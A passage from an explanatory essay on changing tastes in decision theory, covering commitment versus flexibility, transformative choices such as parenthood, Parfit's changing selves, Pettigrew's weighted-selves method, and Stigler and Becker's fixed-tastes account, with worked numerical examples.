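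The two motives can conflict in a single decision. Suppose an old friend will visit Felix in week 2 with probability p, and a visit would make the wine worth 30 that week. Locking the bottle away is still worth 8 to him in week 1. Leaving it in the cupboard is worth 5 if nobody comes and 15 if the friend does, or 5 + 10p on average. So he should leave it there if the chance of a visit is above 30 per cent, although he knows he will drink it too soon if nobody comes. Dekel and colleagues' model allows for people like Felix, who want commitment in some circumstances and flexibility in others.

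*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines cases where a person's tastes change but the best plan still holds. In these cases, researchers can test the person's purchases for consistency much as Afriat did, and the person is less exposed to trades that guarantee a loss.

### When nobody knows the odds

Nora could put a value on flexibility because she knew how likely each mood was. If waiting is free, she doesn't need to know the odds, because choosing on the day gives her 10 in either mood. But suppose a changeable booking costs 3 units, which leaves her with 7. If the chance that she will prefer the walking holiday is p, booking it now gives 2 + 8p on average, and booking the city gives 10 − 8p. The changeable booking is worth buying only if p is between 3/8 and 5/8. If she has no idea of p, she can't use this calculation to decide.

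Nora may not even be able to list the tastes she might have. Dekel and colleagues note that Kreps later reinterpreted the theory of flexibility to cover such cases. A person who vaguely feels that something could change may still choose among menus as if she had a list of possible tastes with a weight for each. This helps an economist describe her choices, but it does little for Nora, because the economist infers the list from choices she has already made, and she is still trying to decide what to choose.

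### Choices that create the taste

Nora's mood arrives whatever she books, but some decisions change the person who makes them. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a small decision, a shopper choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes has no reason to deliberate and just takes one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Large decisions include emigrating, entering a monastery or having a child.

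Oxford University Press describes a person who, by becoming a parent, comes to value parenthood so highly that it outweighs the drawbacks that used to matter more. The following numbers illustrate the problem for a woman called Iris:

| | Value of being a parent | Value of being childless |
|---|---|---|
| Iris now | 4 | 6 |
| Iris if she becomes a parent | 9 | 3 |
| Iris if she stays childless | 2 | 7 |

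Keeping her options open doesn't help Iris, because her values change only after she has chosen. Asking which choice she will approve of later doesn't help either, since she will approve of whichever she makes. Pettigrew discusses the same weakness in a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that the person may approve only because the nudge led to a choice that changed her values.

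Paul, a philosopher, also doubts that Iris can fill in the table at all. *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, so nobody can know beforehand how much it will be worth to them. Iris could treat this like Nora's uncertain mood, asking many parents who once resembled her and using their answers to estimate the odds. But Paul thinks that someone who settled such a question from other people's reports would lose touch with her own values.

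That objection is about how Iris should decide. A forecaster can still use the reports, which might predict her later satisfaction quite well. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) raise a different doubt about whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to decide with. If Iris has none yet, the first row of the table is as uncertain as the others.

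### When earlier and later selves disagree

A person can know exactly how their values will change and still not know what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, which he does in middle age.

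The nobleman's wife already knows what the young man and the old man each want, so better odds would not help her decide which of them she owes her loyalty to. Parfit held that a person's life is a series of overlapping selves, connected by memory and character to varying degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, caring less about one's distant future may be no less rational than caring less about another person. John Rawls disagreed, holding that a rational person has equal concern for every part of their life. But equal concern alone doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because the young man and the old man disagree about what would make that life go well.

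Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother takes over with different favourites. Respecting the consumer's own wishes means little when a different brother is in charge each year. As a practical compromise, Strotz would let people bind themselves for periods that start a couple of years ahead, because they can judge between two distant dates without the pull of an immediate pleasure. This would suit Felix, whose judgment goes wrong only when the bottle is within reach, but it would not help the nobleman's wife, whose husband has changed his mind about justice.

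The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a more general method in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). An outcome's value is a weighted average of the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves give it. The person then weights these values by the outcomes' probabilities, as usual. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew compares the weights given to different selves to a moral duty. Future selves deserve some weight because they live with the decision, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put the present self in its current position.

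Iris can apply the method to her table. To keep things simple, she ignores her past selves and gives her future self a weight of w. Each outcome has its own future self, so she compares

parent: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

childless: 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w.

She should become a parent if w is above one half. The method turns a vague worry into a definite question, but her preferences don't determine the weight w needed to answer it.

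The answer also depends on how Iris compares the numbers of her different selves. The zero point is arbitrary, so adding 3 to every value in the middle row of the table changes none of the preferences she would have as a parent. But it raises the 9 to 12, and she should then become a parent if w is above two sevenths. To use the method, she needs a common scale for these selves. Economists have the same problem when they try to add up different people's utilities.

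Another objection is that giving weight to future selves can favor changes that nobody would welcome. Suppose Iris now rates a life of counting blades of grass at 0, but a drug would make her rate it at 100. Even if she gives her future self a weight of only a tenth, that life scores 10, which is more than either life in the table could score. She could give less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones, but parenthood changes her values too, so the same rule would count against having a child.

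One could avoid these problems by setting w to zero, so that only present values count, since the present person is the one deciding. But then Felix would be right both to lock his wine away in week 1 and to break the lock in week 2.

### Holding tastes fixed

Some economists would say that most of these people have not changed their tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they argue, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. The professor with the timetable is an ideal case, because she wants the same thing every day, a short walk.

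To cover harder cases, Stigler and Becker suppose that households use market goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as health or the appreciation of music. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. Experience has halved the time each unit takes, so the listener consumes more units. If consumption triples from two units to six, listening time rises from two hours to three, and it looks as if the listener has developed a taste for music. If consumption rises only to three units, listening time falls to an hour and a half.

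With heroin, experience has the opposite effect. Suppose a unit of euphoria used to take one dose and now takes two. A user who cuts back from four units of euphoria to three still goes from four doses to six. According to Stigler and Becker, addiction to heroin grows because demand for euphoria responds little to its price. They infer that a tax would reduce an addict's use only slightly, whereas a rise in the price of a "beneficial" addiction like music would reduce consumption a lot.

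They explain habits by the cost of looking around. Suppose it costs C to find the cheapest shop, where the item costs p, and that the price there then creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase. The shopper keeps costs down by buying about

r = √(2C / (δp))

times from the same shop before searching again. If a search costs $9, the item costs $10 and the price rises by 5 per cent each time, r is 6. An observer would see loyalty to a shop, followed by a sudden change of heart, in someone whose preferences never moved.

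These explanations link one observation to another, so they are more than redescriptions. An economist can estimate how demand responds to price, and then check whether use grows with experience as the theory requires. But nobody can directly observe a unit of euphoria or a stock of musical skill. If economists could invent a new hidden skill whenever a prediction failed, the claim that tastes are fixed would be as untestable as a utility function that can change at any moment.

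Stigler and Becker partly concede this. They call their hypothesis "trivial" because it only means applying standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, but also demanding, because economists who adopt it can't give up and attribute behaviour to tastes. They want it judged by how much it explains, and by that standard its record is mixed. It explains the professor and the loyal shopper well. So far it explains little about the low-income taxpayers in Boston, whose changes in income barely predicted changes in their patience, though Stigler and Becker were mainly concerned with widespread or lasting behaviour.

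The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several reasons to think tastes change. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, adults no longer enjoy what they loved as children, and people who practise self-restraint are often trying to change what they want. Some apparent changes of taste are really changes of belief. A woman may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste because she no longer believes it prevents cavities, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. But learning new facts can change preferences only in limited ways, so it probably can't account for every change.

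The choice between the two accounts greatly affects what advice to give. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the effects is better off than if someone had prevented the use. This follows if the user's tastes stayed fixed, but not if heroin changed them, because the earlier and later selves may then disagree. The same record of doses is consistent with both accounts. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (1985) describes the general difficulty that tastes are hard to study, yet economists need them both to explain choices and to judge outcomes.

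### Choosing a model for the job

If the same behaviour fits both fixed and changing tastes, there may be no need to choose a single model. Veit takes this view of transitivity, because scientists use simplified models for different purposes, and an assumption that is false of people may still serve some of those purposes well. Veit therefore rejects the question of whether transitivity is true of rational agents in general. Even if most of the data fit transitive preferences, as Regenwetter and colleagues argue, Veit thinks economists still need models without transitivity.

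A model by the biologist Alasdair Houston and colleagues shows why. An animal that has to survive the winter chooses between foraging options that offer equally nourishing food but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk of meeting a predator. When the animal's energy reserves are moderate, its best strategy for survival includes circular choices. No utility function over the foraging options fits those choices, but a single number, the chance of survival, ranks the possible strategies. A biologist can use the strategy to predict the animal's next choice and the chance of survival to explain it. Similarly, Nora's preferences among holidays shifted while her ranking of bookings stayed stable.

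Veit's pluralism is sensible, but it needs a test that a model can fail. Otherwise a defender of utility functions could answer any bad prediction by saying that the model was meant for something else. It helps to fix the purpose in advance and compare the function with the alternatives. Suppose an adviser has a client's answers from ten years ago, and their correlation with what the client wants today is 0.3. If the average answers of similar people have a correlation of 0.4, then by the earlier illustration they capture 40 per cent of the attainable gain, while the client's old answers capture 30 per cent. An adviser who had to choose one should use the average answers rather than the client's old utility function, even if that function was perfectly accurate ten years ago.
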